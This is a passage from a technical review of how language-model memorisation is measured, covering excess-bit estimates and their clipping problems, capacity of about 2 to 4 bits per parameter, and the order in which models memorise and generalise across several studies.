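For the term with both θ and θ̂, Morris and colleagues use whichever of the two gives the shorter code, −log2 max{q(x), p(x)}. Subtracting gives

estimate(x) = −log2 p(x) + log2 max{q(x), p(x)} = max{0, excess(x)}

The estimate of memorisation is the number of excess bits, or zero if that number is negative. For natural text, where the true probability p(x) is unknown, the estimate uses a reference model's probability instead.

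The estimate leaves out the bits needed to indicate which code was used, but a person decoding the message would need that information. Taking the larger probability for every string gives numbers that add up to more than 1 (about 1.94 for the ideal memoriser), so they don't form a distribution. Averaging p and q does give a distribution, and its code is at most 1 bit longer than the better of the two. For the ideal memoriser, this average is the equal mixture, which has 3.09 excess bits where the memoriser has 4. The difference matters for a 10-bit string but hardly at all for a 704-bit one.

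### What clipping at zero leaves out

Replacing negative values with zero makes sense for someone compressing a string, because they can ignore the model whenever the true process gives a shorter code. But the replacement discards information about the model, as the small language illustrates.

| Model | Excess bits, training string | Excess bits, held-out string | Mean estimate, training | Mean estimate, held-out |
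|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent coin flips | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal generaliser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal memoriser | 4 | −∞ | 4 | 0 |
| Equal mixture | 3.09 | −1 | 3.09 | 0 |
| Only strings beginning with 0 | 1 or −∞ | 1 or −∞ | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The estimates are the same for the ideal generaliser and for a model that has not learned the copying rule at all. They also don't show that the ideal memoriser gives every new string a probability of zero.

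The bottom row shows a different problem: clipping can make the model appear to have memorised strings it has never seen. On fresh draws from p, unclipped excess bits average −D(p‖q), which is never positive. Clipping removes the negative values that would offset the model's chance overestimates. If the strings whose probability the model overestimates have total probability a under p, the mean clipped estimate on fresh draws is at most a × log2 (1/a), which never exceeds 0.53 bits per string. That is small next to 704 bits, but over a million short strings it could add up to 530,000 bits of apparent memorisation. Applying the same estimate to held-out strings shows how large the error is in practice.

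Clipping can also hide real memorisation. Suppose a model has not learned the copying rule and would normally need 20 bits to encode each string, but it has partly stored one training string and needs only 12 bits for that one. The model then holds 8 bits of information specific to that string. The true code length is 10 bits, so the excess is −2 bits and clipping sets the estimate to zero. The unclipped value shows that the model predicts the string less well than the true process does, but it doesn't reveal the 8 bits either. Measuring them requires a left-out baseline, which is the code length the same model would give the string if it had trained on everything else.

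## How much can a model store when there is nothing to generalise?

Uniform random strings make excess bits much easier to interpret. Once a model has learned that all tokens are equally likely, its code length for a string of 64 tokens is 704 bits, or 11 bits per token, and further training can't lower the average for strings it hasn't seen. The strings are also independent, so training on the others doesn't help predict the one left out. The true code length and the left-out baseline are therefore both 704 bits, as long as the model's predictions for unseen strings aren't overconfident.

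### A plateau at about 3.6 bits per parameter

In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues used these strings to measure *capacity*, the most bits about its training data that a model of a given size can store. They trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model size on larger and larger datasets, for a million steps each, using five random seeds. For each dataset, they added up the bits saved on the training strings, and they took the largest total as the capacity.

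On a small dataset, a model saves almost all 704 bits of each string, so its total saving grows with every string added. As the dataset gets larger, the total levels off. At 3.5 bits per parameter, the limit for a model with a million parameters is about 3.5 million bits, which is the content of roughly 5,000 strings. With 50,000 strings, the total is about the same, so the average saving drops to 70 bits per string.

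Capacity was close to proportional to the number of parameters. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number, and 3.83 in float32, which uses 32. Doubling the bits used for each parameter added only 9% to capacity, so most of the extra bits don't store training data. Allen-Zhu and Li instead rounded models after training. Their models lost no stored facts when rounded to 8 bits per parameter, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

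One set of figures in the 2025 version of Morris and colleagues' paper is inconsistent with the rest. To check that training had run long enough, they tracked a model described as having 8 million parameters. On most datasets of 16,000 strings or more, it ended up storing between 3.56 and 3.65 million bits, but at 3.51 bits per parameter, a model of that size should hold about 28 million. A dataset of 16,000 strings also contains only 11.3 million bits, so a model with room for 28 million would have stored nearly all of it and not yet reached its plateau. The totals would fit a model with about 1 million parameters, so a wrong label seems likelier than a wrong capacity. They are still close enough to each other to suggest that training had mostly converged, except on the two largest datasets, where the model ended at 2.95 and 1.98 million bits. Morris and colleagues expected those two totals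 to rise with more training.

All these capacities are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most, and the last part of a model's capacity takes a long time to fill. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers to give random labels to pairs of numbers. If f is the dataset's information content as a fraction of the model's capacity, the training time was roughly

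epochs to memorise ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f)

where an epoch is one pass through the data. By this formula, a dataset that fills 10% of capacity takes about 37 epochs and one that fills 50% takes about 3,100. The fit doesn't extend much beyond 50%.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured storage repeatedly during training. They started from a small pretrained model and trained all 2.2 million of its parameters on random strings like those of Morris and colleagues. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The last figure is close to Morris and colleagues' 3.83 for float32, and storage was still rising by a few percent with each doubling of training time.

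### Double descent at capacity

Morris and colleagues also recorded the loss on unseen random strings. It peaked around the point where the dataset began to contain more bits than the model could store, and fell again with larger datasets. This is a form of *double descent*, which researchers usually show by plotting test loss against model size. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) describes a sharp peak near the size at which a network can just fit its training data, followed by a second fall. Morris and colleagues varied the amount of data instead.

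With random strings, this may happen because a model that has stored many strings makes confident predictions, which are nearly always wrong on an unseen string. If the model gives one token a probability of 99% and a different token comes up, the loss on that token is about 17.6 bits, compared with 11 bits for a uniform prediction. Once the data exceed capacity, the model can no longer predict even its training strings confidently, and its probabilities move back towards uniform. The second descent can't go below 704 bits per string, so it only undoes the earlier overconfidence. Examples of natural text have something in common, and Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store them separately has to share information between them, which leads to generalisation.

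An experiment on image classifiers supports the idea that overconfidence contributes to the peak in test loss. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* reports results for networks of different widths trained with some or all labels replaced by uniform noise. With 20% noisy labels, individual networks showed the peak. Averaging over many sampled networks softens the confident mistakes of any one network, and the resulting ensemble did not show the peak.

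Double descent may matter little for ordinary language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of these models, perhaps because common training practices such as early stopping suppress it. Morris and colleagues did the opposite of early stopping, training for a million steps on fixed sets of strings.

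### Storing facts instead of strings

Nobody wants a chatbot to recite random tokens, so other researchers have measured capacity with invented facts. Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of fictional people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun uniformly at random. These attributes have about 2.1 × 10^14 possible combinations, or 47.6 bits per person. The names come from 160 million possibilities. The sentences around the facts vary each time a biography appears, with 50 templates for each attribute, and a model can learn this wording as a general pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li leave it out and count only the savings on names and attributes:

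stored bits = N log2 (N₀ / e^a) + N log2 (S₀ / e^b)

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names and S₀ the number of attribute combinations. The model's losses on names and attributes, in natural-log units, are a and b. Both terms measure excess bits. The ceiling on average excess applies to the names, so even a perfect model saves only log₂(N₀/N) bits per name, which is 4 bits for ten million people.

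The best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer that could correctly recall every fact in a given set. The facts had the form (Paris, capital of, France), but with the last item picked at random. The datasets ranged from 45 to 49,920 facts. Each fact appeared up to 40,000 times in training, and an automatic search tuned the learning rate, weight decay and other settings.

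The width of a one-layer transformer (the length of the vector that represents each token) needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A width of about 19 was enough for all 49,920. At that width, the attention and feed-forward layers have only 4,617 parameters, while the facts contain about 700,000 bits. Storing them all there would require 152 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which has a separate vector for every entity and grows with the dataset. This table contains 99% of the parameters, and including it lowers the figure to about 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues report between 2.04 and 2.19 for all datasets of 1,560 facts or more.

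They also held the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the embedding table was much smaller and the model needed a width of 45. The two models stored about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, counting every parameter, so the total number of parameters changed far less than the width did.

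Song and Ye's experiment with random labels is similar to this last case. They assigned a label to each of several thousand pairs drawn from a small vocabulary, but measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. Their model had two layers and was trained differently, so the gap has several possible causes, probably including Basareh and colleagues' heavier tuning.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found that models stored between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter when trained on strings of 100 random bits. They counted all 100 bits as stored once the model predicted 90% of them correctly. When a string only just passes, the model has stored about 56 bits of it, because specifying which ten predictions were wrong takes about 44. But a string with 89% of its bits predicted correctly adds nothing to the total.

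| Study | Material | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 64 random tokens | Savings in code length | 3.51 (bfloat16), 3.83 (float32) |
| Tan and colleagues, all parameters | 64 random tokens | Savings in code length | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters on the same model | 64 random tokens | Savings in code length | 2.0–3.4 (trainable parameters only) |
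| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Savings on names and attributes | 2 (1,000 exposures), 1 (100 exposures) |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Every bit of a perfectly recalled dataset | 2.04–2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Savings in code length on the labels | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 100 random bits | 100 bits per string at 90% accuracy | 0.5–1 |

### Why the numbers differ

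The way of counting explains some of the spread, but training matters as much. With a fixed batch size B and T training steps, each of N examples appears BT/N times on average, so the model sees each example less often when the dataset is larger. Basareh and colleagues argue that this makes capacity look smaller than it is, and they avoided the problem by using the whole dataset at every step. Tuning also had a large effect. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters in the layers had to grow roughly as N^1.5 instead of as (log N)^2.

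Tan and colleagues inserted random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, into a dataset and fine-tuned a model on it for three passes. The model stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times.

The number of exposures a model needs to learn a string also varies. Nguyen and colleagues showed their models some strings far more often than others, and the models learned the rare strings later in training but from fewer exposures. In the 12-layer models, a string that was a hundred times rarer needed about 1/25 as many exposures. To test directly whether models need fewer exposures later in training, the researchers replaced all the training strings with new ones partway through. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen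 at the start, and the largest one-layer model learned some new strings from a single exposure.

So training on random strings has an effect that carries over to other strings, seemingly because the model gets better at storing them. Its accuracy on the new strings started no higher than chance, so it hadn't learned anything about the process beyond uniformity. Excess bits still measure only what the model has stored about each string.

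How much a model stores per parameter also depends on where the trainable parameters are. Tan and colleagues measured this with LoRA, which freezes a pretrained model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. For each weight matrix it modifies, the adapter learns two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. The *rank* is the width of the thin matrices, so a higher rank means more parameters. On the 2.2-million-parameter model, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.40 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the weights could change. Among three adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one attached to the feed-forward (MLP) layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, the one attached to attention stored 2.03, and the one spread over both stored 2.99. Prompt tuning, which trains a sequence of vectors placed before the input, stored only 0.19 bits per parameter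 with a similar number of parameters.

A frozen model can also limit an adapter for reasons that have little to do with storage. On a base model with random weights, a rank-16 adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter. The base's output scores were so small that no adapter could raise a token's probability above about 2%, which saves at most half of the token's 11 bits. After Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than on either of their pretrained bases.

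The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is what one family of models achieved on one kind of data with a particular training recipe, not a constant of transformers. Researchers nevertheless apply figures from artificial data to real models. Allen-Zhu and Li use theirs to predict that a sufficiently trained model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to support estimating the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they know. However, its estimates come from a curve fitted to 93 open models rather than from the capacity figures, and their 90% prediction intervals extend about a factor of three either way.

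Real training data also contains a lot that isn't worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text, using seven junk tokens for every useful one. At 100 exposures, the model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When they put a special token in front of every useful passage, capacity fell only by a factor of 2, so the junk had not simply used up the space.

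### When learning registers as zero

A transformer with fresh random weights starts out close to uniform, so before training it needs about 704 bits to encode a random string. A pretrained model starts much further from uniform because it assigns higher probability to tokens that follow the patterns of real text. Tan and colleagues found that before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, needed 1,068 bits for the average random string, and Pythia-70M needed 1,958. Their estimate of memorisation, like that of Morris and colleagues, sets negative excess bits to zero. An adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B therefore has to save 364 bits on a string before its estimated memorisation rises above zero, and an adapter on Pythia-70M has to save 1,254.

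This can produce misleading readings. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on 3,200 strings, stored 54% of their content, or 2.22 bits per parameter. On 6,400 strings, the same kind of adapter scored zero at every checkpoint. The adapter had clearly learned something in runs that scored zero, because the code length of unseen strings fell from 1,068 bits to about 840. But someone who had tried only the larger dataset would have concluded that the adapter had no capacity.

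That fall of about 228 bits is generalisation, since it occurred on strings the adapter had never seen, and the estimate correctly excludes it from memorisation. But clipping would also hide real memorisation. If a training string needed 800 bits under an adapter and unseen strings needed 840, the adapter would have memorised 40 bits, but the estimate would be zero because 800 is more than 704. For random strings, the average number of bits needed for unseen strings under the same model is a good substitute for the left-out baseline, and using it would reveal those 40 bits.

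Tan and colleagues had the same problem with two-digit secrets, which contain 6.6 bits each. They trained one adapter by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a model when its sampled answers are correct. The average code length of a secret fell from 9.1 bits to 8.9, and the memorisation estimate was zero. But the code length fell by 0.48 bits for the secret the model had guessed correctly most often (ten times), compared with an average of 0.10 bits for secrets it had never guessed, so the model had probably learned a little about individual secrets.

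For ordinary training examples, they used a measure without clipping. They took the number of bits fine-tuning saved on 2,000 three-digit additions from the training set and subtracted the number it saved on 2,000 held-out additions. To correct for one half being easier than the other, they measured the same gap in adapters trained on entirely different sums. After this correction, supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples and GRPO about 57, although both reached roughly the same accuracy.

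## Do models memorise before or after they learn the rules?

Training models on random strings can't show which comes first when a model could either store its examples or learn the process that generated them. Two papers from 2026 appear to give opposite answers. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues write that "models memorize until their capacity fills" and then begin to generalise. Wang and colleagues found that small transformers generalised from the earliest stage of training and memorised later, and they contrast this with Morris and colleagues' account.

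But Morris and colleagues compared models trained on larger and larger datasets, while Wang and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and followed each model as it trained. "First" therefore means "on small datasets" in one paper and "early in training" in the other, so both findings could be true.

### A grammar with half its strings in training

The main experiment by Wang and colleagues used their grammar with six categories, labelled A to E and U, each containing ten tokens. Every string follows the order UABCDE or ABCDEU, so no category has a fixed position, and a model has to learn which categories follow which.

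A model that knows nothing about the language has a code length of 6 × log2 60 = 35.44 bits per string. Knowing the grammar reduces this to 20.93 bits, made up of 1 bit for the position of U and log2 10 = 3.32 bits for each of the six tokens. Learning the grammar therefore saves 14.51 bits on every string, whether or not the model has seen it.

The tokens from A to E can form 100,000 different five-token "cores". Wang and colleagues used 50,000 cores for training and another 5,000 for testing. They combined each core with all ten U tokens in both positions, which gave 20 strings per core. The training set therefore contained 1,000,000 of the 2,000,000 possible strings. The held-out strings use tokens that appear in training, but their cores do not.

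The three models had one, two and four layers, and represented each token with 8, 32 and 64 numbers respectively. Each trained for a million steps on 128 strings at a time, which amounts to 128 passes through the data. The researchers used no dropout or weight decay, two common techniques that can discourage memorisation. Every 100 steps, they measured the average code length of strings from 4,096 training cores and 4,096 held-out cores.

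In all three models, the training and held-out averages started near 35.44 bits and fell together towards 20.93. Since the held-out average fell too, the models were learning the grammar at this stage and storing little about particular cores. The averages later separated, more so in larger models. The smallest model stayed close to 20.93 bits on both. In the middle model, the training average fell below 20.93 bits while the held-out average gradually rose above it. The largest model showed the same split much more strongly. The pattern was the same in three runs with different random seeds.

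Wang and colleagues also compared individual strings at 200 checkpoints from step 5,000 onwards. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,024 strings the model had already trained on and 512 held-out strings, and calculated how often a training string had a shorter code than a held-out one. If a model's errors are unrelated to which strings it saw, this happens about half the time. All three models started near 50%. The smallest stayed only slightly above that, the middle one rose to about 88%, and the largest approached 100%. The first checkpoint came before the end of the first pass through the data, so the model had seen each sampled training string only once.

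### At most one bit to gain

With a million training strings, the average excess bits in this experiment can be at most 20.93 − log2 1,000,000 = 1 bit, which is very low. The training set is half the language, so a model can at most double the average probability of the training strings.

A model can get worse on held-out strings without any such limit. The table shows what happens if a model that knows the grammar shifts probability from the unseen half of the language to the training half, keeping it evenly spread within each half.

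| Probability on the training half | Bits per training string | Bits per held-out string |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (grammar only) | 20.93 | 20.93 |
| 90% | 20.08 | 23.25 |
| 99% | 19.95 | 26.58 |
| 99.9% | 19.93 | 29.90 |

Raising the total probability a model gives its training strings from 90% to 99.9% lowers the loss on a training string by only 0.15 bits but raises it by more than 6 bits on a held-out one. If the gap between the average losses on training and held-out strings is wider than 2 bits, most of it comes from worse predictions on held-out strings. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has stored.

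The models still have a lot to store, since specifying which 50,000 of the 100,000 cores were in training takes about 100,000 bits. Judging by their dimensions, the three models had roughly 2,000, 29,000 and 207,000 parameters. At 3.5 bits per parameter, they could store about 7,000, 100,000 and 700,000 bits. These capacities match the order in which the models memorised, although capacity per parameter varies a lot with training.

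The design also favours learning the grammar first, because the grammar saves 14.51 bits per string and memorisation can save only 1 more. With a training set of 1,000 strings, memorisation could save up to 11 bits beyond the grammar, so the order might be different.

This experiment also doesn't clearly contradict Morris and colleagues. A model that hasn't yet learned the grammar would need about 35 million bits to store a million strings at 35.44 bits each, far more than even the largest of the three models could hold. Their account also predicts that a model with so much data should generalise.

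A smaller experiment in Wang and colleagues' paper is a better test. Its language has 250 tokens in five categories. A token from category M is always followed by one from N, and a token from P by one from Q, while U tokens fill the remaining positions. The training set has only 8,000 sequences of five tokens, which take about 320,000 bits to encode for a model that has learned nothing. The largest model had roughly 850,000 parameters, enough to store about 3 million bits at the same rate. It could have stored the training set several times over, but it still learned the rules first.

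The researchers checked this with artificial tokens. They averaged the model's internal vectors for the M tokens, did the same for the P tokens, and fed the model points on the line between the two averages. By step 300, after fewer than three passes through the data, the model predicted N tokens for points near the M average and Q tokens for points near the P average. So it had learned something about the categories as a whole and could apply it to vectors that didn't belong to any real token. This pattern had weakened by step 76,000 and later disappeared. By then, the model no longer expected an N token even after the exact M average, although it still favoured the right category after real tokens.

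### When storing the answers is faster than learning the rule

A rule can also be much harder to find than a set of token categories. Song and Ye studied division modulo a prime number p, where the answer to a/b is the number from 0 to p − 1 that gives a when multiplied by b, ignoring multiples of p. They trained two-layer transformers on half of all the possible questions and tested them on the rest. Small transformers are known to *grok* tasks of this kind, which means that they get the training questions right well before they can answer new ones. (An earlier version of Morris and colleagues' abstract used the term for the point where capacity fills, but the 2026 version drops it.)

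Grokking does not depend only on whether a model has enough capacity to memorise the training answers. Song and Ye found that models with more than enough capacity could still learn to answer new questions as soon as they had learned the training ones. For p = 113, random answers to the 6,328 training questions would contain about 43,000 bits. A model would need about 55,000 parameters to store them, at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured with random labels.

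Their explanation compares two learning times. Generalisation time is the number of epochs a model takes to reach 99% accuracy on unseen division questions. Memorisation time is the number it takes to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels with the same information content as the division answers. Small models learn the rule before they could have memorised the answers, so they show no delay. Large models memorise faster and generalise later. The smallest models do neither within the training budget.

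The order changes with model size because memorisation speeds up much more than generalisation as models grow. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, doubling the size of a model whose data fill half its capacity cuts memorisation time from about 3,100 epochs to 190. The same doubling cuts generalisation time only by a factor of about 2.2.

Over ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which the two times were equal (the crossing point) closely tracked the size at which grokking began in all ten random seeds, with a rank correlation of 0.988. The observed size was typically about 32% smaller than the predicted one. The crossing point depends on how accuracy is scored, since switching dropout off during scoring made memorisation appear two to fourteen times faster. The prediction was less reliable with other training settings. When the researchers varied weight decay, for example, they could locate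 both sizes in only 19 of 42 cases, and the crossing point didn't predict the start of grokking significantly better than the prime and the weight decay alone.

Song and Ye also tested the formulas' prediction for larger primes. A larger prime means more answers to store, so only larger models can memorise them quickly, but larger models also learn the rule faster. Above a prime of about 168, memorising the answers and learning the rule should never take the same time, and no model of any size should grok consistently. In the experiments, five models still grokked consistently at primes of 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199. A delay of just one epoch in every seed can count as consistent grokking, so this definition includes much shorter delays than the dramatic ones that made grokking well known.

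### Two ideal predictors

The experiments so far infer what a model has learned from its accuracy or code lengths. In some artificial tasks, researchers can go further and calculate exactly what a perfect memoriser and a perfect generaliser would predict, then see which one the model resembles. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this with linear regression. Their transformer received a series of inputs x, each with a noisy output y, and had to predict the output for the next x. Each series had its own hidden coefficients w, with

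y = w · x + noise

Each choice of the coefficients w is one task. The true process draws w from a bell curve, but training uses a limited set of tasks drawn from that curve in advance. The inputs and noise are new every time, so the model can memorise the list of tasks but not any particular series.

The memorising predictor has no information about where tasks come from except this list. It averages the training tasks, giving more weight to those that better fit the examples in the prompt. The generalising predictor uses the bell curve instead, so it can estimate any coefficients. It performs ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line while pulling the coefficients slightly towards zero.

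In a one-dimensional example, suppose the training tasks have only two slopes, 0.5 and 2, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The prompt comes from a new task with slope 1 and contains four examples, all with x = 1 and y = 1. These examples are far more likely under a slope of 0.5 than under 2, so the memorising predictor estimates 0.504. Ridge regression gives 4/4.25 = 0.94, which is much closer to 1. But if the true slope were 0.5 and the examples all had y = 0.5, the memorising predictor would be almost exactly right and ridge regression would give 0.47. Training favours the memorising predictor because it is the best possible predictor for the training tasks.

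Raventós and colleagues used eight coefficients and up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the memorising predictor. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks. They found a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks. Training on more series per task moved the model towards the memorising predictor below this threshold and towards ridge regression above it.

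They tracked a smaller model, with a lower threshold, throughout training. With few tasks, its predictions first approached ridge regression, then drifted towards the memorising predictor. The turning point came later with more tasks, roughly in proportion to the number of tasks to the power 0.47. With enough tasks, the drift had not begun even after 2 million steps.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, repeated the regression experiment and added two other settings. In one, the model predicts the type of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the balls drawn so far. A memorising predictor infers which of the training urns those balls probably came from, while a generalising one estimates the urn's proportions mainly from the balls themselves. In all three settings, the transformers moved from memorising to generalising as the number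 of training tasks grew. With an intermediate number of tasks, they moved from generalising to memorising as training continued.

Their explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They treat the model as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights that change during training:

log-odds of the memorising predictor = γ × t^(1−α) × ΔL − C

Here t is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. C is the penalty for its extra complexity, since it has to include the whole list of tasks. The constants γ and α describe how quickly the model learns from data. At the start, t is small and the penalty dominates, so the model generalises. The first term grows with training, and the two predictors have equal weight when

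t = [C / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would make this time four times as long. More tasks raise the penalty, and they also shrink ΔL, because a long enough list of tasks looks much like the distribution it came from. The switch to memorising can therefore come too late to reach with any practical amount of training. In the UABCDE grammar, ΔL corresponds to the 1 bit per string that a memoriser can save compared with using the grammar alone.

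Wurgaft and colleagues fitted γ, α and a third constant, which controls the complexity penalty, to part of the data from 11 training runs. The resulting formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs, including in conditions not used for fitting (an average R² of 0.97 for regression). They estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data, which is a rough guide to how hard the predictor is for a transformer to learn. Models with wider feed-forward layers memorised more readily and had a smaller fitted complexity penalty.

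Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens with very many tasks. In the urn experiment, models kept moving slowly towards the memorising predictor even then. But the measurements differ slightly, since Raventós and colleagues emphasised the distance to ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues measured which predictor the model was closer to. A model that approaches both predictors, but the memorising one slightly faster, would fit both descriptions.

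How a network learns can also affect which predictor it matches. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) trained simple networks to judge whether two noisy inputs showed the same symbol. They calculated the best possible performance for a predictor that knows only the training symbols and for one that can handle any symbol. Networks whose internal representations changed substantially during training matched the predictor that can handle any symbol. In a version of the task without noise, networks whose representations barely changed needed many more training symbols to do well on new ones.

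### Training time and dataset size

The regression and urn experiments show both orders in the same models, depending on whether the researcher adds tasks or training steps. Diffusion models behave similarly. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models began to produce good samples at about the same point in training however much data they had. Memorisation began later, at a point proportional to the number of training examples. Above a certain dataset size, which depended on the model, overfitting disappeared however long training lasted.

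A made-up example shows how this could produce both findings. Suppose a model is trained for 100,000 steps. It starts to generalise at step 1,000, and it starts to memorise at a step equal to ten times the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, memorisation starts at step 10,000, so the finished model has memorised its data. With 50,000 examples, memorisation would not start until step 500,000, after training has ended, so the finished model still generalises. Researchers who compare only the finished models will see memorisation on the small dataset and generalisation on the large one, as Morris and colleagues did. If they instead follow the first model through training, they will see it generalise and then memorise, as Wang and colleagues did.

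The gap between learning the rules and memorising examples also depends on the size of the model. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a network of width 4,096 had memorised more than 95% of its training examples within 4,000 epochs, while one of width 256 had memorised barely 10% after 100,000. Valid samples became more common before memorisation rose in every model, but the gap was shorter in the larger ones. A researcher who checked a large model only occasionally could miss the stage when it produced more valid samples but had not yet begun to memorise more examples.

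So the two findings are compatible as descriptions of what the researchers observed. They conflict only if Morris and colleagues' statement is read to mean that a model can't start to generalise until it has filled its capacity. The evidence is against that claim. Wang and colleagues' 850,000-parameter model learned the rules with most of its capacity unused, and some of Song and Ye's models generalised immediately although they had room to memorise the answers. Wang and colleagues' model later memorised its data, which fits Morris and colleagues' results well because the model was large and the dataset was small.

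Generalisation doesn't always come first either. Song and Ye's larger models learned their training answers before they could divide. Division answers look unrelated until a model has found the rule, whereas a model can gradually learn that N tokens follow M tokens, with each example improving its predictions for the others. Weight decay may explain part of the difference in how training ended. Song and Ye used heavy weight decay, which tends to favour simpler solutions, and stopped training once a model had succeeded on both old and new questions. Wang and colleagues used none and continued training long after their models had learned the grammar.

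Natural text contains both easy patterns and details that follow no pattern. Word order helps with every sentence, so a model can learn it from many different examples, but it can predict a stranger's phone number only by memorising it. Whether memorisation comes before or after learning the rules may therefore vary across a corpus, and even within a single document.

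## When does the true probability miss memorisation?

Excess bits measure a model against perfect knowledge of the process that generates the data, which few trained models have. A model that has learned a language imperfectly gives most unseen strings less than their true probability. It can store a lot of information about a training string and only raise that string's probability to its true value, which gives zero excess bits.

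### Sentences that reach their true probability

LeBrun and colleagues observed this pattern in 2022, using their frozen GPT-2-medium as the true process. They drew a million sentences from it and used them to train new GPT-2 models in three sizes and an LSTM about as large as the smallest GPT-2. For each sentence they computed log q(x) − log p(x), which is excess bits in a different unit.

On 500,000 held-out sentences, the new models usually assigned lower probabilities than the true process did, and the shortfall was largest for the rarest sentences. Some shortfall was certain in advance because the mean excess on fresh draws is −D(p‖q), which is never positive. This doesn't imply that the shortfall should be largest for rare sentences, so that pattern is an empirical finding.

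The researchers also followed GPT-2-medium through training, with the sentences sorted into 50 equal groups by true probability. Around the fifth epoch, the model's probabilities for the training sentences came very close to the true ones in all 50 groups at almost the same time. Its probabilities for the held-out sentences never came that close, and the rare sentences stayed about as far behind the common ones as before. The training sentences had almost no excess bits at that point, so that measure alone would have missed that the model predicted them better than equally probable unseen sentences.

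LeBrun and colleagues describe the error on training sentences as converging to zero. But training does not use p, so there is no obvious reason for the error to stop at zero. A model that stored a million different sentences could reduce their average code length to 20 bits, while the three sample sentences in the paper have true code lengths of roughly 25, 42 and 60 bits. With more epochs, the model would probably have given the training sentences more than their true probabilities, resulting in positive excess.

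More data reduced the shortfall but didn't remove it. In another experiment, the models trained on 500,000 fresh sentences in each of 60 rounds, 30 million in total. The error on held-out sentences fell at first and then levelled off. No sentences were reused, so repeated passes can't explain the remaining error. To find out where the missing probability had gone, the researchers made up to 30 random edits to each held-out sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. GPT-2-medium gave the heavily edited versions too much probability, so part of its probability was going to strings that the true process would hardly ever produce.

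LeBrun and colleagues made four versions of the true process by changing its sampling temperature. Models trained on the more predictable, lower-entropy versions underestimated the probability of held-out sentences more. The researchers suspect that natural language has more structure than text sampled from GPT-2, which would make it harder to learn. Their models also belonged to the same family as the true process, which should have made the task easier. Both points suggest that excess bits could miss more memorisation in real text than in this experiment. However, this is an older result from small models, and there seems to be no published replication with larger ones.

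### What the model would have known anyway

The obvious remedy is a left-out baseline. If q₋ₓ is the model trained without x, the number of bits saved by including x splits into two parts:

log2 q(x) − log2 q₋ₓ(x) = [log2 q(x) − log2 p(x)] + [log2 p(x) − log2 q₋ₓ(x)]

The first bracket is the excess, and the second is how many more bits the left-out model needs for x than the true distribution does. In the equal mixture of generaliser and memoriser, a training string has 3.09 excess bits. Without that string in its list, the mixture would need 11 bits for it, 1 more than the true distribution, so training on the string saves 4.09 bits in total. If x is an independent draw from p, the second bracket averages D(p‖q₋ₓ), which can't be negative. Excess bits therefore understate, on average, how much the probability a model gives an example depends on having trained on it.

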